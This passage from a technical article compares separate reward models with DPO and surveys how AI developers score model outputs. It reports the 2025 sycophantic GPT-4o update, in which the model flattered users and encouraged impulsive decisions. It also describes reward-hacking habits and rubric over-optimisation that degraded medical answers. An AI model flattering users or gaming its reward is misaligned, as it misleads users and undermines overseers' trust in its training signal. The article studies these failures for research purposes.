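The first experiment used two-word summaries, which are much simpler to write. In this setting, online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

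For the other test, they made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the true reward. This metric measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement, even though the DPO policy could still improve, as another pass of offline training raised its score slightly.

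Both results match the prediction, but each has another plausible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and the coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may be inaccurate because it has no access to the reference summary, and we would not expect training against an inaccurate scorer to help.

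If this explanation is right, the gap should also disappear with unlimited data, because enough pairs would determine the best policy directly. The gap stayed roughly constant across dataset sizes, which doesn't confirm the prediction but doesn't rule it out either, because the largest dataset may still have been far too small. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. That seems fair, and several causes may well contribute.

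### Does ranking accuracy tell us about the final policy?

Swamy and colleagues use the generation-verification gap to explain why online training produces better policies and why explicit reward models rank held-out summaries more accurately than implicit rewards do. They attribute the second result to DPO having to learn something more complicated.

In Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, the DPO policy learned to rank routes without learning to write them, which counts against the explanation for ranking accuracy.

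The experiment did not compare the DPO policy with one trained by reinforcement learning, so it leaves the claim about final policies open. Reinforcement learning could also fail if the starting model almost never writes a correct route, because training would rarely sample one to reward.

Swamy and colleagues also used each scorer to select the best of several summaries. Scorers that were more accurate on held-out pairs selected better summaries, and with enough samples, ranking the scorers by accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by the quality of the summaries they selected. The link is weaker for trained policies, as Malik and colleagues showed with PPO runs.

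A more direct test would train the same starting policy against an explicit reward model and against an implicit reward, with everything else equal. The iterative DPO runs of Lin and colleagues are close to this test, and the explicit reward model produced the better policy. This supports the view that a better scorer leads to a better policy, but we can't tell from these runs whether the explicit reward model was better because it had learned a simpler rule or because it depended less on exact wording.

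## What does a separate reward model offer that DPO does not?

A separate reward model can score any response, whether or not developers use reinforcement learning. They can use the scores to label new responses, choose among samples, filter training data, train several policies and balance competing goals. They can also test the model before any policy learns from its scores, which matters for safety. DPO has a substitute for most of these uses, but many of the substitutes bring back a scorer in another form.

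### Scoring new responses without new labels

A reward model fitted to many preference pairs can score any response to any prompt in one pass through the network, whereas each pair covers only two responses. InstructGPT's reward model scored 256,000 responses in a single PPO run. People would have had to make 128,000 more judgements to compare those responses two at a time.

The nearest substitute in DPO is to let the policy label its own responses with its implicit reward. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, this produced roughly a quarter of the improvement that an explicit reward model did. Developers can also pay people to label new pairs in every round, which is more reliable but slow and expensive.

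### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, improves the output without further training, and it also works for a policy trained with DPO.

The table shows how much the quality of the selected response depends on the scorer. It gives that response's calculated average quality, in standard deviations above the model's average response. The calculation assumes that the quality of the model's responses to a prompt and the scorer's errors both follow bell curves.

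| Samples | Perfect scorer | Scorer that ranks two-thirds of pairs correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

In best-of-N sampling, a scorer that ranks two-thirds of pairs correctly achieves half the possible gain, and one that ranks three-quarters correctly achieves about 71%. Small differences in accuracy can therefore change the gain substantially. Lin and colleagues found that Mistral's explicit reward was 3 points more accurate than its implicit reward on unfamiliar data. If that gap held for samples from a single policy, the explicit reward's gain from best-of-N would be about 20% larger.

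Real scoring errors are less regular than a bell curve implies, and a large N increases the chance of selecting a response that the scorer overrates. The risk is limited for moderate N because the selected responses stay fairly close to the model's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence between the two as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 1.8 for 16 samples.

A developer without a reward model can rank samples by the implicit reward. Sampling already produces the policy's log-probabilities, so the only extra computation is one pass through the reference model for each response. But the reference model is as large as the policy, while a separate reward model can be much smaller, as InstructGPT's was.

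### Filtering training data

Best-of-N sampling takes a lot of compute in a product because the model has to write N responses for every one that a user sees. Rejection sampling does this extra generation during training instead. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, keeps the best and fine-tunes the model on those. Lambert describes instruction tuning, reward modelling and rejection sampling as the simplest complete way to preference-tune a model using a reward model. Reinforcement learning can later replace rejection sampling.

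The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts. The best available answer to one question and the worst answer to another might both score 2. Developers who use the scores to filter responses can avoid this problem by keeping the top response to each prompt instead of every response above a fixed score.

DPO doesn't provide a way to filter data before training, so its users usually rely on another model, such as GPT-4 for Zephyr or a generative reward model for Nemotron 3. An existing DPO model could also filter the data using its implicit reward. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* argues that DPO has made reward models more common, since every DPO policy contains one, but less likely to be used.

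### Using one scorer for several policies

A developer can train several policies against one reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Developers can also reuse a preference dataset such as UltraFeedback, but its responses are fixed, while a reward model can score the responses each new policy generates.

Reusing a reward model across policies from different lines of models risks the mismatch between reward model and policy that Malik and colleagues found so harmful. A policy can also improve until its responses no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on. A developer who keeps a reward model for several generations of policy will therefore probably need to update it occasionally with new labels, though far fewer than training a new one would take.

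### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

The most helpful answer to a question is not always the safest. A developer can train one reward model for each quality and combine their scores with a weight w:

total = w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · safety

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasp nest. Response A gives full instructions but hardly mentions the danger, and scores 3 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. Response B gives less detail but explains when to call a professional, and scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety.

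| Weight on helpfulness | Total for A | Total for B | Modelled preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 31% |

The order reverses when the weight w is about 0.43. To change the balance, the developer changes w and retrains the policy with the same labels and two reward models. In best-of-N sampling, the change takes effect at once because it only alters which sample is selected.

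Choosing the weight takes some care because the two models' scores may be on different scales. If safety scores range over ten points and helpfulness scores over two, a weight of 0.5 makes safety count for much more than half.

In ordinary DPO, the labels fix the balance between helpfulness and safety. Response A is chosen at a weight of 0.5 but rejected at 0.2. To change the weight, the developer would have to find every pair whose order changes, swap its labels and train again. Knowing that A is more helpful and B is safer isn't enough to decide whether to swap their labels, because the order depends on the size of each difference. The developer needs numerical ratings for both qualities, or a fixed rule that puts safety first, like the one Xu and colleagues used.

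Another possibility is to train two DPO policies, π_h on helpfulness labels and π_s on safety labels, with the same reference model and β. By the formula for the best policy from which DPO is derived, multiplying the two policies adds their rewards, so the best policy for the weighted total is

π(y | x) ∝ π_h(y | x)^w · π_s(y | x)^(1 − w)

This lets the developer change w without retraining. However, the system has to run both policies for every response, and applying the formula one token at a time is only an approximation. The method also assumes that each DPO run has found the best policy for its own reward, which likelihood displacement makes doubtful.

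### Testing a scorer before a policy learns from it

A separate reward model determines what training will reward, and developers can test it before they train a policy with it. If they score a dangerous answer and a refusal and find that the dangerous answer scores higher, they can correct the reward model before any policy learns the behaviour. Interconnects argues that reward models also let researchers audit language models without the messiness of prompting them.

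In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to one-word answers. They used ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 256,000 tokens for models based on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3.

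Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one based on Gemma scored words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, and slurs and words for violence lowest. The one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

The researchers then compared the models with human rankings from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, so the two put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Between two reward models, the average was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The website's users ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, but the reward models ranked the phrase 6,591st on average.

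Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of minority groups appear too often in the unsafe, rejected responses that reward models learn from. The website's users were volunteers who don't represent the public, and they saw pictures alongside the names. These differences could explain some disagreement, but a gap of more than 6,000 places is hard to explain this way.

They also searched for longer replies with very high scores. One result for "What is the best thing ever?" included the phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful". A policy might learn to write high-scoring nonsense like this under heavy optimisation, but the researchers found this example without training a policy.

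When the researchers ranked tokens by the probabilities of fine-tuned language models, common words such as "The" and "A" came out on top. A policy's probabilities are harder to interpret than a reward because they reflect how common a word is as well as how good an answer it makes. The researchers therefore count the loss of an inspectable reward model among the drawbacks of DPO. Their study doesn't show how far a reward model's biases would pass into a policy, because the KL penalty and the rest of training also shape its output.

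### Values that come from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up on the contrast between "love" and "freedom" in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "freedom") or communion (such as "family" and "love"). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

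To test whether the base models caused the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Narrowing it substantially took about 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen, another open family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A pair of existing reward models trained with a different method showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs.

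These experiments used short answers and only a few dimensions of value, but they show that a reward model can reflect something other than the preferences it was trained on, and that testing can reveal this.

The study also offers a partial substitute for DPO users. The researchers treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, using the same log-ratio as in DPO. The raw log-ratio was dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

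score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

They checked the measure by fine-tuning a small Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. When they compared Gemma with Llama, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes.

A developer could inspect a DPO policy in the same way, by comparing it with its reference model, but would have to train the policy first and then fix any problems in the policy itself. A trial run on a smaller model might reveal some problems earlier, but Christian and colleagues found that the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, so a small model may not be a good guide to a larger one.

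### Explaining individual scores

Word rankings show broad tendencies but not why one particular answer outscored another. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose reasons. Given two responses and their scores, the explainer names a specific behaviour that may account for the difference, such as restating the user's details. Another language model then adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

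The team trained the explainer with DPO, using explanations that passed as the chosen examples and those that failed as the rejected ones. For a reward model based on Llama 3, 48.4% of the best explainer's explanations passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. More than half still failed, so a developer should test each explanation before relying on it.

For a reward model based on Mistral 7B, the method uncovered six habits that a policy could exploit:

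- padding an answer with repetition
- using more polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own context
- mentioning related topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

The researchers then tried to remove such habits from three reward models. They wrote the habits into rejected responses, kept the better responses as the chosen ones and trained the reward models further on these pairs. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a scorer avoids favouring responses that are only superficially attractive.

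| Reward model | Before | More ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, based on Llama 3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

RM-Mistral-7B gained 8.5 points in total, but 6 of them came from ordinary data alone. Knowing the habits added only 2.5 points for that model and less than half a point for the Skywork model. The researchers did not train policies against the repaired reward models, so we don't know whether those policies would have behaved better.

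### A research programme built on reward models

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward modelling as a general approach to AI safety, before most work on RLHF for language models. They wanted to build agents that act according to a user's intentions, and they divided the problem into two parts. A reward model learns from feedback what the user wants, and the agent then learns through reinforcement learning how to achieve it.

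The approach assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails when a task is too complicated for a person to judge alone. Recursive reward modelling is meant to address this by having people first train simpler agents to help them evaluate. For example, a user judging a computer chip design might rely on agents that assess its speed, heat output and security flaws. The user's judgements then train a reward model for the chip-designing agent, which might later help to evaluate something harder.

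Much of this would still work without a reward model. People could use the same assistants to compare two designs and then train the designing agent with DPO. The assumption about judging would still be needed, since DPO also learns from judgements.

Replacing separate reward models with DPO would remove a learned goal that exists separately from the agent pursuing it. Leike and colleagues wanted researchers to test that goal, search for cases where it goes wrong, and measure its uncertainty so that people could give feedback where it was most needed. The work on tokens and explanations described above is a modest start on this. DPO puts the goal and the behaviour in the same network, so when a policy acts badly, it is harder to tell whether it learned the wrong goal or learned the right one and pursued it poorly.

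### Could developers do without a separate scorer?

However, a separate reward model is another possible source of error. A commenter on *direct preference optimization in one minute*, an Alignment Forum post, doubted that reward models can capture every pattern in human preferences, and noted that larger ones had performed better in Gao and colleagues' experiments. On this view, even the largest reward models probably miss something, so it is better not to depend on them. Reward models also inherit values from pretraining, so a policy trained against one based on Gemma might absorb Gemma's tendencies in addition to its own.

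A DPO policy also starts from a pretrained model and can over-optimise, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the errors. None of the studies above measures whether developers find and fix enough mistakes in a separate reward model to make up for those it adds.

A developer could also inspect the preference data directly, for example by counting how often the longer response wins or reading all the pairs that mention a particular group. This works for both DPO and RLHF, and it can catch bad labels before training. But it can't show how a network will generalise from the pairs. Christian and colleagues trained two base models on identical data and got reward models with different values, so no audit of that data could have found the difference.

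Language-model judges are a stronger alternative. A judge can score new responses, choose among samples and filter data, and a developer can change the balance between helpfulness and safety by rewriting its instructions. It can also produce reasons, although these may not be what determined its verdict. The main drawback is that writing out an assessment takes much more computation than one pass through a reward model. Judges are a reason to give up scalar reward models, but they are still separate scorers with their own biases, so using them doesn't show that training can do without a scorer.

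### Graded labels

Some datasets record how much better one response is than another, for example "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that DPO can use this extra information too, so a developer does not need a separate reward model for it.

Earlier methods adjusted the Bradley-Terry loss by hand. The developers of Llama 2 required a larger gap in reward when the preference was stronger, but Lambert notes that Llama 3's developers dropped this because it helped less at scale. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn a set of thresholds that divide the possible gaps into levels. Suppose that there are five levels and the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If response A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, the model gives these probabilities:

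| Label for A | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 1 − σ(2 − 1) | 27% |
| Slightly better | σ(2 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1) | 35% |
| About equal | σ(0.5 − 1) − σ(−0.5 − 1) | 20% |
| Slightly worse | σ(−0.5 − 1) − σ(−2 − 1) | 14% |
| Much worse | σ(−2 − 1) | 5% |

Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to maximise the probability of the recorded labels. It also penalises large thresholds. Without that penalty, once the model had placed every pair in the right level, training could keep reducing the loss by scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor.

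In tests with explicit reward models, the version with symmetrical thresholds had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. One such model made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. When it was wrong, the gap between the two responses' scores was 87% smaller on average. Part of that reduction may only reflect a smaller scale of scores, because the penalty on thresholds also holds down the rewards.

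The DPO version replaces the reward gap in the loss with the implicit reward gap and changes nothing else. Afsharrad and colleagues derive this version but leave testing it to future work, so their results don't show whether it trains better policies. KTO gives more practical evidence that DPO-style training can handle other kinds of label, since it trains on responses rated individually as good or bad.

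A reward model makes it easier to change the type of label. The developer can fit it to pairs, ratings or graded comparisons and leave the reinforcement-learning stage unchanged. In DPO, a new type of label changes the loss that trains the policy, so the developer may have to retune β and the learning rate.

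## Did frontier laboratories keep reward models, and what scores their outputs now?

There is good public evidence that the largest laboratories still use trained models to score their policies' outputs. There is only patchy evidence that they still fit networks with a scalar head to preference pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and at least one leading developer, DeepSeek, says it has given up scalar reward models. The common claim that the largest laboratories kept reward models while open-source developers moved to DPO can refer to either practice.

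In 2023 the evidence that frontier laboratories kept reward models was mainly hearsay. That December, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the leading laboratories clearly kept reward-model training separate from policy training, "based on many conversations". He was well placed to hear this, but he named no laboratory, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. Developers have published more since then, although most describe how they score outputs in only a few sentences.

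### Llama 3 used a reward model and DPO

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a recipe with both. Training after the pretraining stage ran for six rounds, and in each round Meta:

1. collected new human preference pairs and trained a reward model on them
2. had the best earlier model write several responses to each prompt, typically 10 to 30, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest
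3. fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected responses and other examples
4. trained the result with DPO, mostly on the newest preference pairs.

Meta used the reward model to choose data for fine-tuning and applied DPO directly to people's labels. It also tried PPO, but reported that DPO needed less computation on its large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

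Meta had the staff and hardware to use PPO for Llama 3, but it preferred DPO for training the policy and also kept a scalar reward model. Llama 3 is therefore an exception to the usual account that big laboratories use reward models and everyone else uses DPO. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, groups Llama 3 with Tülu 3 as a mature version of the InstructGPT recipe with extra stages.

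### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

The most detailed public account of reward signals at OpenAI followed a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The update, released in late April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it first fine-tunes its models on good responses and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI also sets the weight of each signal.

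The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the user-rating signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.60, so training rewards flattery even though neither scorer has changed.

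OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from the other changes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The account shows that OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several reward signals in 2025, but not what the primary signal was. It is fairly safe to infer that OpenAI used a learned model to predict user ratings, because during reinforcement learning the policy generates new responses that no user has rated. However, a thumbs-up applies to a single response, so this doesn't show whether OpenAI still trained any reward model on preference pairs.

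The case also complicates the argument that developers can test a separate scorer before a policy learns from it. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. The finished model did well on its standard tests, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and it released the update. Scoring a few hundred pairs of honest and flattering replies with the new reward might have revealed the problem earlier. DPO or KTO would not have avoided it, since either would have learned the same bias from the same ratings.

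### What other developers have disclosed

Anthropic and Google say less about individual reward signals. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists human feedback among its training techniques, along with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. The card doesn't describe the scorer that turned those judgements into rewards. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names reward modelling as a training stage and mentions verifiable and generative rewards. Both documents predate the companies' 2026 models.

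Alibaba was more explicit, reporting in 2025 that it had used a scalar reward model to train Qwen3. The last stage of training used three sources of reward: programmed rules, a language model that compared responses with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The reward model scored responses to open-ended requests, which had no reference answer.

DeepSeek says it scored maths and code with rules when training R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a policy could exploit their errors in a long training run, but it still used them for general requests. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company then replaced scalar reward models with a generative one for tasks that are hard to verify, because scalar models need extensive human annotation.

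The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a reinforcement-learning stage in which the model interacts with real and synthetic environments. Nain (2025) adds, in notes on the report also titled *Kimi K2*, that Moonshot combined verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model judges responses against written criteria.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mixture of scoring methods. Programs and a language-model judge check answers to problems with known solutions, and a stronger language model uses detailed rubrics to grade helpfulness and safety.

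Scalar reward models still appear in new recipes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, trained its released version against a reward from Skywork, a family of scalar reward models. On Arena-Hard v2, which uses a language model to judge answers, the score rose from 83.06 to 89.05 on hard prompts and from 38.56 to 52.97 on creative writing. The other benchmarks monitored, such as competition maths, moved by at most 1.3 points. Part of the gain may reflect preferences that the reward model and the judge share, but it makes sense that a preference-based reward mainly improved tasks whose answers no program can check.

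| Model | What scored its outputs | Scalar reward model fitted to preferences? | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | A reward model, to select samples | Yes | Developer's statement |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Programs, a judge with reference answers and a reward model | Yes | Developer's statement |
| GPT-4o (2025) | Several reward signals, one based on user ratings | Unknown | Developer's statement; inference that a learned model predicted the ratings |
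| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Human feedback and AI judgements | Unknown | Developer's statement |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Programs and learned rewards, some of them generative | Unclear | Developer's statement |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Programs and self-judging with rubrics | Not mentioned | Summary of the developer's report |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | Programs and a judge with rubrics | Not mentioned | Developer's statement |
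| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Programs and a generative reward model | No | Developer's statement |
| Rufus-Air (2026) | A Skywork reward in the final run | Yes | Developer's statement |

All nine models in the table had some learned scorer, if the inference about GPT-4o is correct. Only three clearly used a scalar reward model fitted to preferences, and the most recent of these comes from an open recipe, not a leading laboratory.

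### Verifiable rewards for maths and code

The largest change since 2025 is that programs now supply much of the reward. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects problems that have a known answer or a set of tests.
2. The policy writes a group of responses to each problem.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against the tests. It gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
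4. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

DeepSeek carries out the last step with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Where PPO uses a value function to estimate the expected reward, GRPO uses the average reward of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

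Xiaomi trained coding agents on tasks drawn from real GitHub issues, with unit tests as the reward. Its best specialist model trained by reinforcement learning solved 74.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The general model solved 67.8% before it learned from the specialists.

The main weakness of these checks is that they don't work for every task. A program can't tell whether a condolence letter is tactful, for example. The checks can also be wrong or incomplete, and a policy that finds a way to pass bad tests gets full reward. Xiaomi removed tasks whose correctness judgements were unreliable and tasks that were too easy to teach the model anything. It also built working test environments for only about 70% of the software projects it tried.

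A learned model may do some of the scoring even on "verifiable" tasks such as coding. For web development, Xiaomi recorded videos of the finished pages running in a browser and had a vision model score their appearance and behaviour.

### Generative reward models

For open-ended tasks, DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model, which reasons in writing before it gives a score. The procedure is roughly as follows:

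1. The developer prepares a prompt with a rubric that describes what a good response should do.
2. The policy writes a response.
3. The same network, now acting as a judge, assesses the response against the rubric.
4. Reinforcement learning uses the resulting score to update the policy.

DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to train the network as a judge, so the network learns to write and judge at the same time. The company says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the network can use its own reasoning to extend them to new tasks.

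A DPO policy that labels its own responses with its implicit reward also uses one network to generate and score responses, but DeepSeek's judge writes an explicit verdict.

*DeepSeek-V4* claims highly robust scoring but doesn't report its judge's accuracy separately or compare the judge with a scalar reward model trained for the same policy. Razin and colleagues tested a simple generative reward model and found it somewhat less accurate than explicit reward models on new chat responses. That model wrote no reasoning, so its results probably understate what DeepSeek's judge can do.

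Using one network as both policy and judge also risks rewarding mistakes, because if the policy has learned something false, the judge probably has too. A separate reward model may make different errors, especially if it comes from another base model, though Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between base models can harm training in other ways.

### Graders that apply a written rubric

Other developers give the rubric to an existing language model, which acts as the judge and stays unchanged during training. For example, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports. The judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the training program divides each score by 4 and averages the results, weighted by the importance of each criterion.

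Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the judge gives scores of 4, 2 and 0. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the rubric reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or 0.67. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric reward makes up half of the final reward. Formatting and citations count for 20% each, and the use of search tools for 10%.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge answers yes or no for each criterion. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) can give no, half or full credit, and has to write a sentence or two of reasoning. If a program can check a criterion, the judge only finds the relevant answer in the response and passes it to the program. This seems sensible, since the judge doesn't have to estimate something that a program can calculate.

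A rubric-based reward is easier to inspect than a single scalar score. A developer can see which criterion a response failed and rewrite that criterion without collecting new preference pairs. But a rubric measures quality imperfectly, so a policy can learn to satisfy it while giving worse answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a severe example. The researchers trained two models with rubric rewards and tested how appropriately the models answered HealthBench-consensus, a set of medical questions excluded from the training data.

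| Model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 54.1 | 66.3 | 26.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.5 | 75.6 | 29.5 |

Training against the rubrics roughly halved both scores, while supervised fine-tuning raised them. A likely reason is that rubrics tend to list things an answer should include, so adding more of those things can increase the reward even if the answer becomes less suitable for the person who asked. This is the same kind of over-optimisation that occurs with reward models.

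A larger KL penalty reduced the damage. With β at 0.04, the smaller model trained with ProRubric, the researchers' improved method, scored 53.6, almost the same as before training. Its answers covered slightly more of the expected points (28.4 compared with 26.6). The penalty seems to have protected the model mostly by limiting how much it changed.

This result comes from small models in one field, and a carefully written rubric may do better. But it shows that replacing a scalar reward model with readable criteria doesn't remove the need to check the policy's answers another way.

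### Distillation from several specialists

Developers who use different scorers for maths, code, web research and conversation have to combine the results in one model. If they train the model on everything at once, progress in one area can harm another. In several recipes from 2026, developers instead train a specialist model for each area and then teach a single student from all of them. Xiaomi calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

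The process has three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a general model, then trains specialist teachers, mostly by reinforcement learning with rewards suited to each area. In the last stage, the student writes its own responses, and the teacher for the relevant area assesses every token. A token's advantage is:

log( π_teacher / π_student ) + α · A_outcome

The two probabilities are those the teacher and the student give the token, A_outcome is an advantage based on the reward for the whole response, and α sets its weight.

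Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%. The first term is log 3, or about 1.10, so training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the first term is −1.39, so on its own it makes the token less likely. But if the whole response is correct, with an outcome advantage of 1.73, and α is 0.5, the total is −0.52. The outcome reward partly offsets the penalty on a token that led to a correct answer but that the teacher would rarely have chosen.

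Feedback on every token is useful because modern tasks can be very long. Lambert shows a Microsoft AI chart in which the median software-engineering attempt takes 93 minutes and 249 turns. It is hard to tell from a single pass or fail at the end which of those turns helped.

#### Where the scorers enter

Scorers affect distillation mainly through the teacher models. A teacher trained with unit tests or a rubric passes on the behaviour those scorers rewarded, even if no scorer runs while the student trains.

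The formula behind DPO makes this precise. If a teacher is the best policy for a reward r, with a KL penalty of weight β, then

log( π_teacher / π_ref ) = r / β − log Z

Substituting this into the KL divergence between the student and the teacher gives

KL(student ‖ teacher) = KL(student ‖ reference) − (average reward) / β + log Z

Log Z doesn't depend on the student, so making the student match the teacher is the same as maximising the two-stage RLHF objective, which is the student's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The teacher's probabilities act as an implicit reward. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the student receives this reward on new responses it generates itself. Real teachers are never exactly optimal, so the student also learns their mistakes.

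The outcome term gives scorers a more direct role. Xiaomi includes it by default and calls its source an outcome reward model, but doesn't make clear whether that is a learned network or a program. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 also uses the outcome term, so that the student isn't held to the limits of a single teacher. That model's teachers include a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs. The copy does much the same job as the reference model in DPO.

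#### How well it works

The results for MiMo-V2-Flash are good but uneven. Five of the twelve benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.3 | 93.9, reinforcement learning | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2, reinforcement learning | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0, the student itself | 54.1 |
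| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1, the student itself | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7, supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area is too strong, because the student gained less than a third of the possible improvement on BrowseComp and got worse at creative writing.

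Specialists trained by reinforcement learning were the best teachers for maths, code and tool use. On the two Arena-Hard tests, which have no program to check the answers, no teacher beat the student's starting point. The rubric-based rewards may have been weak, but Xiaomi doesn't list a writing specialist among its teachers, so the student may have lacked a suitable one.

A stronger teacher doesn't always help. *MOPD* (2026) replaced a maths specialist, which came from the same starting model as the student, with a stronger outside model. With one version of the loss, two of the five benchmark scores fell from 51.8 and 64.8 to below 1, and training collapsed after about 18 steps. With another version, which uses only the probability of the token the student wrote, performance declined but did not collapse. The outside teacher was probably scoring text in a style it would never have written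 itself.

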